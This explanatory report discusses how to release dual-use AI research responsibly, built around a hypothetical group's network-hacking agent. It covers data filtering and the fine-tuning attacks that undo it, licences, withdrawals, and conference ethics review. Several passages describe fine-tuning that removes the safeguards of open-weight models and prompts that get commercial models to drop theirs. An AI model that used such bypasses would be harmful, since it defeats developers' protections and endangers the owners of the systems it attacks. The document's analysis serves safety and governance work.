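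Their filter works in two steps. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small classifier checks whether it is about the hazardous topics or only mentions, say, a pathogen. About 92% of the documents in the main training set did not need the second step, and the whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught, 8.4% of the main training set.

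O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the hazardous topics when given no list of answers to choose from. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which a harmless user might do, quickly disabled one of those added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

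This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing power. The attack used texts from a collection called WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. People must register before they can download these texts.

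The documents a filter removes are hazardous because someone could train a model on them to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, although they considered the substitute topics in them fairly harmless.

Filtering has other limits. If a user pastes a relevant passage into the prompt, a filtered model can still answer questions about it. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking after training made this harder, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. However, a person who can find such a passage may not need the model's help with it. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien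 and colleagues suspect that toxicity doesn't depend on specific knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. Their models were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size, so the results may not carry over to better ones.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, also excluded hazardous data from its training. Such measures do not replace a decision about who should have the weights. In 2026, Happe and colleagues reported that users can still bypass or remove the guardrails of open-weight models.

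The hypothetical group can't filter the pretraining data because it started from a model that someone else had already trained. It could remove hacking text from its fine-tuning data, but that would defeat the purpose of the fine-tuning, which was to make the model good at hacking. Even a group that trained its own model would find hacking harder to filter than virology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming and system administration.

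### Choices for the invented group

The group can now choose a form of release for each part. It should add its fine-tuning data to the list of parts, because anyone with that data and the original model could cheaply rebuild the fine-tuned weights.

| Part | Release form | When the group reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Full release | Before each new version |
| Prompts | Full release, except any that bypass a provider's safeguards | On the date agreed with the providers |
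| Fine-tuned weights | Hosted, for approved applicants, on the practice network only | After a year |
| Fine-tuning data | Described in the paper but withheld | Together with the weights |
| Run logs | Full release after cleaning, except the run that found the flaw | When it publishes the working proof |
| Flaw description | Paper only on 3 June, with the working proof on 1 December | If attacks begin earlier |

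The group had already found that its scaffold did little better than a simple one, and that the gap did not widen with a newer model. It used its own prompts in that comparison, so the small gap includes any advantage they gave. Withholding the prompts would make the result harder to check and would hardly slow an attacker down. The case for withholding is stronger for a prompt that gets a commercial model to drop its safeguards, because several companies may still be working on a fix.

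The logs need more care than the table suggests. The log of the run that found the flaw contains the exact steps for breaking into the remote-access product, so the group must withhold it until the working proof is released. When the group cleans the other logs, it should also remove any bypass prompt it is withholding. Someone who did not do the cleaning should then search the files again.

Hosting the weights is the most expensive choice in the table, and the group chooses it because its fine-tuned model took over a test network, which earlier open-weight models could not do. An applicant gives a name, an institution and a purpose. The colleague from another department answers within two weeks and gives a reason for any refusal. If the group has no money for a server, it can keep the weights offline and run the model itself for readers who send in a test. This is slower, and readers have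 to trust the group to report the results honestly, so it should send them the complete logs.

A year later, the group runs the newest freely downloadable models on the same practice network. If one of them takes over the network as reliably as the group's model, an attacker gains little from the group's weights, so the group can release them along with the fine-tuning data. If none comes close, the group withholds the weights for another year and then repeats the test.

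## Use restrictions, their enforcement and withdrawal

The invented group decided to publish its scaffold in full, so it no longer controls who downloads the code, but it can still set terms of use. A behavioural-use licence permits use and copying but forbids listed harmful uses. Many such licences are called RAILs (Responsible AI Licenses).

### How a behavioural-use licence works

The research collaborations BigScience and BigCode wrote well-known licences with use restrictions, BigScience for its language model BLOOM and BigCode for StarCoder, which writes program code. According to BigCode, its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, even for profit, as long as the use restrictions always apply.

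An attachment lists the forbidden uses. BigScience's licence, for example, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime. An early BigCode licence also forbids making or spreading malware. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven such licences and finds that almost all forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Someone whose planned use is listed but seems harmless can ask for an exception, and BigScience tells such users to contact whoever licensed the model to them.

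The restrictions are supposed to apply even after someone passes the model on. Anyone who fine-tunes BigCode's model may share the result under any agreement that includes the same list of forbidden uses or a similar one. Without this requirement, someone who wanted to misuse the model could avoid the restrictions by getting it from a third party.

BigCode's licence makes obeying its list of use restrictions "a condition to the grants in this License Agreement", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences. Because of this condition, a user who breaks a restriction loses the licence's permission, and the owner can then sue for infringement if copyright protects the model. The owner might also sue for breach of contract.

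Other kinds of terms work differently:

| Terms | What they allow | What they forbid | Whom they bind | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source licence, such as MIT | Any use, including sale | No use | Everyone who copies the work | A lawsuit, for example over a missing copyright notice |
| Research-only licence | Research | Commercial use | Everyone who copies the work | A lawsuit |
| Behavioural-use licence | Any use not on the list | Listed uses | Everyone who copies the work, if distributors pass the terms on | A lawsuit |
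| Platform's terms of use | Use of the provider's service | Listed uses, and often building a competing model | Account holders | Suspending the account |

A licence can both limit use to research and forbid listed uses, as the AI Pubs RAIL licence does. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large conference, began offering this licence to authors for their code and trained models (AAAI, *RAIL License*, 2023).

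Agent code can carry any of the three licences. CausalNLP's *License and Usage Terms* puts the Causal AI Scientist, a research agent, under the MIT licence, which lets people use it "without restriction". By contrast, according to Rust Digger's copy of the *Responsible AI Source Code License*, people accept that licence's terms just by accessing the software it covers. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AI Scientist (Sakana)* lists the code of The AI Scientist, the paper-writing system from Sakana AI and its university partners, as open source. People use that label loosely, so anyone who wants to build on the system should check the licence file for use restrictions.

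### How many releases use one

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues examined 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face. RAIL licences covered 41,700 of them, or 24.0%, up from 1% in September 2022. Only the open-source Apache licence was more common. Much of the growth came from a few prominent models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from the many versions that other people derived from them. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads.

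The share of models with RAIL licences has since fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found RAIL licences on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models and open-source licences on 61.5%. That is roughly 78,000 RAIL-licensed models, so their number nearly doubled while their share halved. The exact share depends on how researchers sort the licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, put 19.0% of the model licences they counted in April 2025 into a category for machine-learning licences.

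Some developers have dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, first published its Dolma dataset under a licence with use restrictions and then switched to an open one. The switch allowed it to release the OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under the Apache licence.

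McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had chosen a behavioural-use licence. The researchers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One said that licensing was "not our expertise". To help such people, McDuff and colleagues built a website that assembles a licence from ten mandatory and 15 optional clauses. It produced 308 licences in its first 14 months, and nearly half of them covered source code. These licences are still rare in ordinary software. Machine-learning licences made up only 0.2% of those that Jewitt and colleagues found in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

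### Whether the restrictions survive reuse

Jewitt and colleagues tested whether the duty to pass on the terms works in practice. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models and analysed the code's structure to check that each program ran the model. They found 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 of the models. They then used a scanner called ScanCode to identify the repositories' licences and a program to compare them with the models' licences.

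Jewitt and colleagues found licence conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications, or 35.5%. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with a machine-learning licence led to an application with the same kind of licence. The researchers estimate that application developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence.

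The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 3.2%, because those rules do not cover machine-learning licences. Their own rules are better suited to the question, but a conflict is not always a breach. An application's code may have a different licence from the model if the original terms accompany the model. Some applications may also download the model from Hugging Face to the user's computer, and so arguably don't redistribute it. A missing label is not evidence that anyone used the model for harassment or surveillance.

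In a follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 4.2% of machine-learning licences were kept between model and application. The increase probably reflects the new sample, which includes only models that declare their training data (about 7% of those on Hugging Face), rather than better behaviour. BigCode wrote StarCoder's licence with the duty to pass on restrictions in mind, but of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped its label.

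Restrictions also disappear when people modify models. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a modified version of a model to include a copy of the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive from one version to the next. It suggests that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear being sued.

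*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that no model developer, whether a company, university or research group, had sought damages or an injunction over its use restrictions, although some had suspended accounts. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described these restrictions as untested in court.

Despite the lack of lawsuits, people have regularly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence terms would prohibit. It was the San Francisco City Attorney who eventually sued the owners of websites that used open models in this way, relying on California business law.

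### What a licence can and cannot enforce

Henderson and Lemley think developers have good reason to avoid going to court, because copyright may not cover model weights. A court could see weights as a purely functional product of a training process, with no human author. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so if copyright doesn't cover the weights, a user wouldn't need the developer's permission, and breaking the licence's conditions would have no effect under copyright law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, although no precedent has settled the matter.

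Contract law is a weaker fallback because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A person who finds a model's output online never accepted the provider's terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect.

The invented group therefore has a stronger copyright claim to its scaffold than to its weights. Courts accept that copyright can protect source code if a person wrote it, so a group that let a model write most of its scaffold might have trouble claiming copyright. The invented group can improve its chances by avoiding two mistakes.

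One mistake is to publish the scaffold under the Apache licence and list forbidden uses on a separate page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* points out that the Apache licence grants broad, unconditional rights, so a separate page cannot legally limit them. The restrictions have to be in the licence itself. The other mistake is to add restrictions to somebody else's code without checking its licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) explains that the GPL, version 3, requires developers to pass on every freedom they received, so the group could not restrict a scaffold built from GPL code. The Apache licence lets people add new terms to derivative works.

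### Objections to behavioural-use licences

Lawyers and programmers have complained that the terms are vague. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives a hypothetical in which a company improves BigScience's model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. Under the licence, each distributor must "require all of Your users" to follow the restrictions, but it isn't clear whether the victim or BigScience can sue, or whether the company has to. A broad clause against breaking any law also leaves users to guess which country's law the licensor meant.

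Better drafting can solve much of this. McDuff and colleagues propose standard clauses that developers can adapt to their field, so that users don't have to learn new terms for every model. The invented group could write that users may run the scaffold only against systems whose owner has agreed in writing. This is clearer than a ban on "harmful hacking", and it lets a security company attack its clients' networks with permission. The group should also state that it alone can enforce the licence, or name the others who can.

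The conflict with open-source principles is harder to resolve. Free software can be run for any purpose, and any list of forbidden uses limits that freedom. In practice, other developers can't combine the restricted code with GPL code, and a company's lawyers have to read another licence. Henderson and Lemley add that such terms can discourage honest research. They would prefer legislators, rather than private developers, to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable.

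Supporters can reply that some work might not be released at all if it couldn't be released with restrictions. McDuff and colleagues say that research teams without the means to draft their own agreements often had to choose between releasing code without restrictions and keeping it to themselves. When a team would otherwise have kept its code to itself, a restricted release gives other people more access. The argument doesn't apply to a team that would have published anyway, and neither kind of team should call a restricted release open source.

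The most damaging objection, that a determined misuser will ignore the licence, is true. The invented group should not count on a licence to reduce the harm from criminals who break into small firms, because those criminals are already breaking the law and won't be put off by a breach of copyright. Even when the violator is an identifiable corporation, an independent developer may not be able to afford a lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues add that existing tools can detect licensed code in a program but have more trouble detecting what somebody does with it.

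A licence can still be useful without a lawsuit. It gives legal notice, so a firm that resells the scaffold for spying on competitors cannot easily claim it thought the group had no objection. The group can quote the clause in a letter and ask the firm to stop. But the studies of licence drift suggest many users will get the code from someone who has removed the notice. The group could briefly state the main restriction at the top of each source file, where people are less likely to lose it than in a separate document.

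The group can also ask a hosting platform to remove copies that break the licence. This doesn't require a court case, and the platform may act whether or not copyright covers the weights. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Hugging Face staff explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying software's licence. However, 404 Media found that Hugging Face was still hosting models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden. A platform can evidently act on a licence, but it decides whether to do so.

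A licence is most likely to deter ordinary firms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* observes that software companies' lawyers routinely check the licences of code their developers want to use. A company with such lawyers would probably not build a product on a forbidden use. Nobody has measured how often licences deter companies in this way, and the many GitHub projects that dropped StarCoder's label show that plenty of developers don't check. This deterrence matters more for a face-recognition model, which a law-abiding company might sell for surveillance, than for a hacking agent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reasonably concludes that these licences can express what developers expect of users but cannot control harm on their own.

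The invented group has a modest case for putting a behavioural-use licence on the scaffold. The licence would take little effort to write and might stop a careless security company from testing a network without permission, but it would also make the scaffold harder to combine with other research code. If the group expects most reuse to come from other researchers, the MIT licence may be the better choice. The weights, by contrast, run only on the group's own server, so the group can put its restrictions in terms of use and suspend the account of anyone who breaks them.

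### Withdrawing a release

If a release turns out to be more harmful than expected, its authors or the platform can withdraw it. Stanford's Alpaca and the independently produced GPT-4chan were both partly withdrawn soon after release, but different parts remained available in each case.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced their model, *Alpaca*, on 13 March 2023. They had used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. Alpaca inherited the ban on commercial use in LLaMA's licence, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop a competing model.

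The public could try Alpaca on a website. The team filtered harmful content with an OpenAI tool and put a hidden statistical watermark in the output so that others could recognise it. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team closed the demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. Taori and colleagues added that the demo had mostly achieved its purpose of making their research accessible.

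AI Business' *That Was Fast* reported that the 52,000 examples and the fine-tuning code stayed online. The team had not released Alpaca's weights, but LLaMA's had leaked by then, so someone with the leaked file could rebuild Alpaca in about three hours on eight rented processors. The rebuilt version would have neither the filter nor the watermark. Closing the demo stopped casual visitors from producing falsehoods on Stanford's website but did little to stop people with some technical skill. Taori and colleagues wrote at the launch that people could get around their safeguards by training their own model, but they judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk.

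In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a message board known for racist and other hateful content. According to The Gradient, he also let bots powered by the model post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling its users. He put the weights on Hugging Face and strongly recommended against deploying the model without strict limits. He had contacted the platform before the release, but its feature for restricting access wasn't ready.

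After other researchers protested, Hugging Face hurriedly introduced that feature and applied it to the model, then soon blocked the weights altogether. Its staff acknowledged in the discussion thread *Conditions for availability* that the model had some research interest. They had considered a licence as an alternative to withdrawal, but told Kilcher that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used the model only for research.

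By then people had downloaded the weights more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Users in the thread shared links to file-sharing copies and to backups on archive.org. One also posted checksums, which let people confirm that a copy was identical to the original. Hugging Face's block applied only to the weights, not to the code Kilcher had released for running the model on a server, though he never released the code for the bots.

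| | Alpaca | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | The research team | The hosting platform |
| What they withdrew | The public demo | The downloadable weights |
| Reason given | Hosting costs, weak filters and a purpose mostly achieved | No way to limit use to research |
| What stayed available | The training examples and the fine-tuning code | Copies of the weights on other sites |
| What the authors never released | The weights, at least by the time the demo closed | The code for the bots |

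Hugging Face's block still had some value because it removed the model from the most obvious place to look, along with the feature that let visitors try it without installing anything. A person who wanted to generate hate speech with it afterwards had to search for a backup and trust a stranger's file. Kilcher argued that nobody could name a harm his model made possible that existing models didn't. The Gradient replied that his model was ready to produce hate speech and so saved others the work of training one. If that is right, an earlier block would have mattered more than one imposed after 1,400 downloads.

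Withdrawing a model doesn't stop others from rebuilding it. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a later model on Hugging Face, reimplements the idea of GPT-4chan with newer technology. Its makers approve users case by case and say they admit only legitimate researchers, institutions and safety teams. Hugging Face did not offer case-by-case approval when Kilcher first uploaded GPT-4chan.

The hypothetical group should decide how it would withdraw each part before it publishes anything. It can shut off access to the hosted weights within minutes, and nobody outside the group should have a copy. It can delete the scaffold from its own repository and ask GitHub to remove copies that break the licence. But if it chose the MIT licence, people who already have the code may keep sharing it, even if the group puts stricter terms on the next version.

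After a withdrawal, the group should replace the files with a page that gives the date, the reason and a contact address. It should also keep a complete copy offline so that researchers who need to check the original results can request it.

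## Ethics requirements and review at conferences

A conference's reviewers may be the first outsiders to question a release if no review board or funder has done so. They can still ask the authors to withhold a file or restrict access to it, unless it is already public. NeurIPS and USENIX Security let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review.

### A submission to NeurIPS

The NeurIPS handbook (2026) contains the conference's Code of Ethics and requires every main track paper to include a completed checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS required a separate impact statement in 2020 but no longer does. Authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material.

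Several clauses of the Code apply to a hacking agent, and they are hard to reconcile. One asks researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities to recommend or build protection against them. Another calls for safeguards on released models with a high risk of misuse. A third, on human rights, prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this third clause would ban most attack research, since breaking into a stranger's network is illegal. NeurIPS probably does not intend this, because the same Code tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the owner's disclosure procedure. The group should still explain in its paper how people can use the agent legally, on networks whose owners have agreed.

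The Code doesn't define "high risk" either. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated practice tasks in machine-learning research, recorded GPT-5 working on them, and trained open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on about 17,000 of the recordings. The models' average scores on one benchmark rose by 5.7 to 9.1%. It is hard to name a victim of these small models or an attack they make possible, although some people worry about automating AI research. A team releasing them could reasonably say that the clause on safeguards does not apply, but the invented group could not, because its model takes over networks.

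For the checklist question on safeguards, the group could write "Yes. The weights stay on our server, where approved applicants can run the model only against the practice network. We also withhold the fine-tuning data". This is a better answer than "The model is for research use only", which doesn't explain what would stop other uses. Reviewers may consult the checklist but don't have to. NeurIPS tells them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This gives the group less reason to hide a risk.

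A reviewer or the area chair who oversees a paper's reviews can flag it for a possible violation of the Code. Volunteer ethics reviewers then read the paper, describe the risks and recommend changes, and the authors can reply. The ethics reviewers might ask the invented group, for example, who checked the run logs for passwords. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or as emergency requests until 13 August.

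Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider their advice. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the review process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare. In past cases, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

The call for ethics reviewers gives no figures. Outsiders would have trouble counting the cases because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This protects authors from suspicion over an unfounded flag. Yearly totals of papers flagged, changed and rejected would show how much effect the process has without identifying anyone.

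Ethical considerations also affect a paper's ordinary review score. The review form reserves the two highest overall ratings for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and lists such considerations as a possible reason for the lowest rating. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's release plan can therefore lower its score without consulting anyone who knows more about release plans.

Reviewers may also want to run the agent. NeurIPS does not vet submitted code, and recommends running it in a container (a lightweight way to isolate a program from the rest of a computer), in a virtual machine or on a cloud machine without network access. An ordinary container may still let a program reach the network, and the invented agent looks for other machines to attack, so the group should tell reviewers to run it only on a machine with no outside connection.

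NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after the conference, revoke its publication status and inform the authors' institutions. These penalties may deter other authors, but they don't retrieve files that have already been released.

### How ICML treats remote risks

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapted its rules from the NeurIPS Code but asks for less when a risk is remote. According to ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, and explain their decisions. They need not comprehensively address speculative or unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose method. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce the risks they find, where feasible. Authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should address the issue in the impact statement.

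The exception for speculative uses makes sense for a faster way to train neural networks, because almost any misuse of AI could involve faster training. It would probably also cover most misuse of the small research agents. The invented group can't rely on it, because its agent is built to break into networks. A general programming agent that also turns out to be good at finding software flaws is harder to judge. Its developers might call an attack speculative, but AI helped find so many flaws in 2026 that they could hardly call it unforeseeable.

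ICML reviewers flag papers under six headings:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate applications and impact
- responsible research practice
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity

None of these categories specifically covers misuse of a released artefact. ICML's example of a privacy and security issue involves personal data, and its example of an inappropriate application involves weapons. A reviewer could reasonably put a hacking agent under either one, or decide that neither fits and flag nothing. Flags for research integrity issues, such as plagiarism and fraud, go straight to the program chairs without ethics review.

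### Rules at the leading security conferences

Security researchers have published attack tools for much longer, yet their conferences don't agree on how to review them. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, compared the four leading security conferences. The last column of the table below gives the share of papers in which they found terms associated with research ethics.

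| Conference | First mention of ethics in its call for papers | Who examines ethical concerns, early 2026 | Ethics section in every paper | 2024 papers with ethics terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee | Required since 2025 | 28.3% |
| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee | Not required | 20.7% |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 2017 | Ethics committee | Not required | 23.0% |
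| ACM CCS | 2017 | Track chairs | Not required | 16.5% |

The committees work much like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS. After a reviewer flags a paper, one or two members read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. CCS leaves ethics concerns to track chairs, who each handle papers in their own field. A track chair may understand an attack better than a general committee would, but chairs may apply different standards.

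According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, CCS gave authors minimal guidance on ethics in 2024, while the other three conferences gave detailed guidance that covered vulnerability disclosure. For 2026, CCS says that approval from an institutional review board is not strictly required, and it asks authors to reason about ethics beyond what the board requires. This guidance fits the hypothetical group, which did not have to seek board review.

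These differences can affect whether a paper is accepted. One interviewee in Hantke and colleagues' study had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees complained that a conference's guidelines change from year to year, so a group should read the current call even if it has published there before.

### What USENIX Security asks for

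For its 2026 conference, USENIX Security required two appendices of up to one page each, called "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science". The chairs could reject a paper without review if the ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

The ethics appendix normally contains a stakeholder analysis, a method that Davis and colleagues explain in their guide. USENIX Security asks authors to cover the effects of the experiment and of publication separately for each stakeholder, including the research team. Harms include violations of people's rights as well as tangible losses. Authors must list the harms they could not prevent along with those they reduced, then justify both carrying out the research and publishing it. If weighing harms and benefits would lead to a different decision than respecting people's rights, they should explain which they followed and why.

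Under the guidelines, a review board's approval isn't enough, because such boards are not expected to know the norms of security research well. Authors also can't simply copy the procedure of an earlier paper, since the benefits of repeating an experiment may no longer outweigh its harms. It is also unethical to foresee harm, go ahead anyway and then present the damage as a lesson for others. USENIX Security says that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

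The conference expects researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them. The program committee may reject a paper if its authors did not report a flaw before submission and give no convincing reason for the delay. The invented group would meet this rule because it wrote to the maker of the remote-access product three days after its agent found the flaw.

The Open Science appendix at USENIX Security lists every artefact reviewers need to judge the paper and explains how to get each one. Authors have to supply the artefacts with the submission, through links that don't identify them. The conference allows exceptions if the appendix gives the reasons. Its examples are licensing restrictions, harm to people in the study, and attack methods that others could use before defences are in place.

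The last example fits the working proof for the remote-access flaw, which the group can publish once enough users have installed the patch. It fits the fine-tuned weights less well, since no later defence will make them harmless. But the list is not exhaustive, so the group can give its own reasons for withholding them.

The call requires any artefact supplied at submission to stay publicly available as a condition of acceptance, which is a problem when the files are dangerous. If the group gives reviewers the weights to check the results, it might have to leave them online for good, but if it withholds them, reviewers have to trust its numbers. The group should ask the chairs before the deadline whether reviewers can use the hosted model temporarily without the group having to publish the weights.

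USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a much shorter summary of the rules, could also mislead an author. It states that failing to share artefacts publicly and permanently can lead to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, but doesn't mention the exceptions. A cautious student who read only this page might publish something that the full call would have let the group withhold.

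### An ethics statement for the invented group

The group could write its appendix for USENIX Security as follows:

> Our work affects administrators who test their own networks, firms that attackers might target, the maker and users of a product in which our agent found a flaw, and our own team. We ran the agent because administrators need to know what such systems can do. It attacked only machines we own, and a colleague outside the team checked that the network blocked all other connections. To limit the legal risk to our students, we tested only our own copy of the product. We reported the flaw to the maker three days after the agent found it. We published a description after the patch came out and will publish the working proof six months later. We release the scaffold because it did only slightly better than a simple one, and the gap did not widen with a newer model. We withhold the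 fine-tuned weights and their training data because the model took over a test network that earlier open-weight models could not. Approved applicants can run it on our server against a practice network. We will reconsider this after a year. Our scaffold may still help unskilled attackers break into small firms, and we have no way to warn those firms. We think the benefit to administrators and researchers outweighs this risk, but we would have decided differently if the scaffold's advantage had grown with the newer model.

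The draft leaves out the product's name because the public description of the flaw names the people who found it, and reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the paper. The group can add the product's name after acceptance. The Open Science appendix would then list the location of the scaffold, prompts and cleaned logs, and repeat the reasons for withholding the rest.

The most useful parts of the statement are those a reviewer can dispute, unlike a general assurance that the team followed ethical guidelines. For instance, the claim about the scaffold depends on a comparison that the paper must report in full. A reviewer who finds a larger gap than the group suggests can ask the group to reconsider the release.

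### What studies of these rules have found

Before USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory, most security papers did not include one. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 papers by hand and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Of the other 315, 270 had a dedicated section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text. Three researchers first coded batches of 30 papers and discussed their disagreements, then divided up the later papers. The lead author spot-checked a tenth of the total.

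Papers on research involving human subjects were much more likely to discuss ethics. Of the 116 such papers, 102 (88%) did. By subtraction, only 213 of the other 1,038 (about 21%) did. Many of the papers without any discussion contained proofs, system designs or methods for detecting vulnerabilities. Attackers can also use methods for detecting vulnerabilities, so misuse after release was probably a relevant concern for some of these papers.

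The researchers found that more papers mentioned disclosure (257) than weighed risks against benefits (159). A security researcher who reports a flaw follows a familiar procedure and can describe it in a few sentences. Deciding whether to release a general attack tool takes more judgement, and few authors explained how they had made that decision. Some wrote only that they had followed ethical guidelines, without naming any.

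The counts measure what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A careful team may have discussed the risks for weeks without mentioning it, and a study that researchers abandoned for ethical reasons doesn't appear in the proceedings. The 24 interviews help a little. Most of the researchers interviewed found ethics hard to define and tended to think of it as balancing harm against benefit, and one thought it might even be unethical to avoid a little harm that would do a lot of good. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a strong desire to do ethical research but little consistency in people's values or decisions.

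To study the conferences' own measures, Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from program chairs and 37 review forms, and searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms related to ethics. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a program or ethics committee, and ten junior ones.

The compulsory ethics section at USENIX Security 2025 caught many authors by surprise. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because of missing ethics sections. Leading conferences normally reject far more papers than that, so the figure presumably refers to rejections without full review. This is evidence that the chairs enforced the rule, but not that they stopped any harmful research.

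More than half of the interviewees said that writing about ethics helped them reflect on their work, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A chair reported that almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, mostly because of the strict enforcement. Several interviewees would have preferred a checklist like the one at NeurIPS. A checklist would prevent rejections over a missing heading, but it would be even easier to complete without thinking than a written section.

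The main argument for a compulsory section is that the worst papers may come from people who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and who therefore don't write voluntary statements. Reviewers who are equally technical and unaware may fail to flag these papers, so one interviewee suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers. This would take some time, but it would give a conference its first estimate of how much its reviewers overlook.

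Interviewees generally agreed that conferences need the right to reject unethical work, though many saw rejection as a last resort. They pointed out that authors who haven't reported a vulnerability can often still do so during review, but cannot undo the mistreatment of participants. Authors can usually fix a release plan during review too, since they can still remove files from it. Review may therefore have more practical influence on what authors release than on how they ran the experiment, provided they haven't already posted everything.

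Some conferences have instead accepted a disputed paper and printed a warning on its first page. One chair thought this signaled that other researchers should not do similar work. Other interviewees worried that it set a bad precedent and that people who read the preprint would not see the warning.

Advice would be more useful before a project starts, and three of the junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee at that stage. At least four senior interviewees thought committees lacked the time. Two recalled a similar service that had closed for lack of interest. One reason may be that authors whose projects most needed advice never thought to ask for it. Stanford's review avoided that problem by withholding grant money until applicants had taken part, which a conference cannot do.

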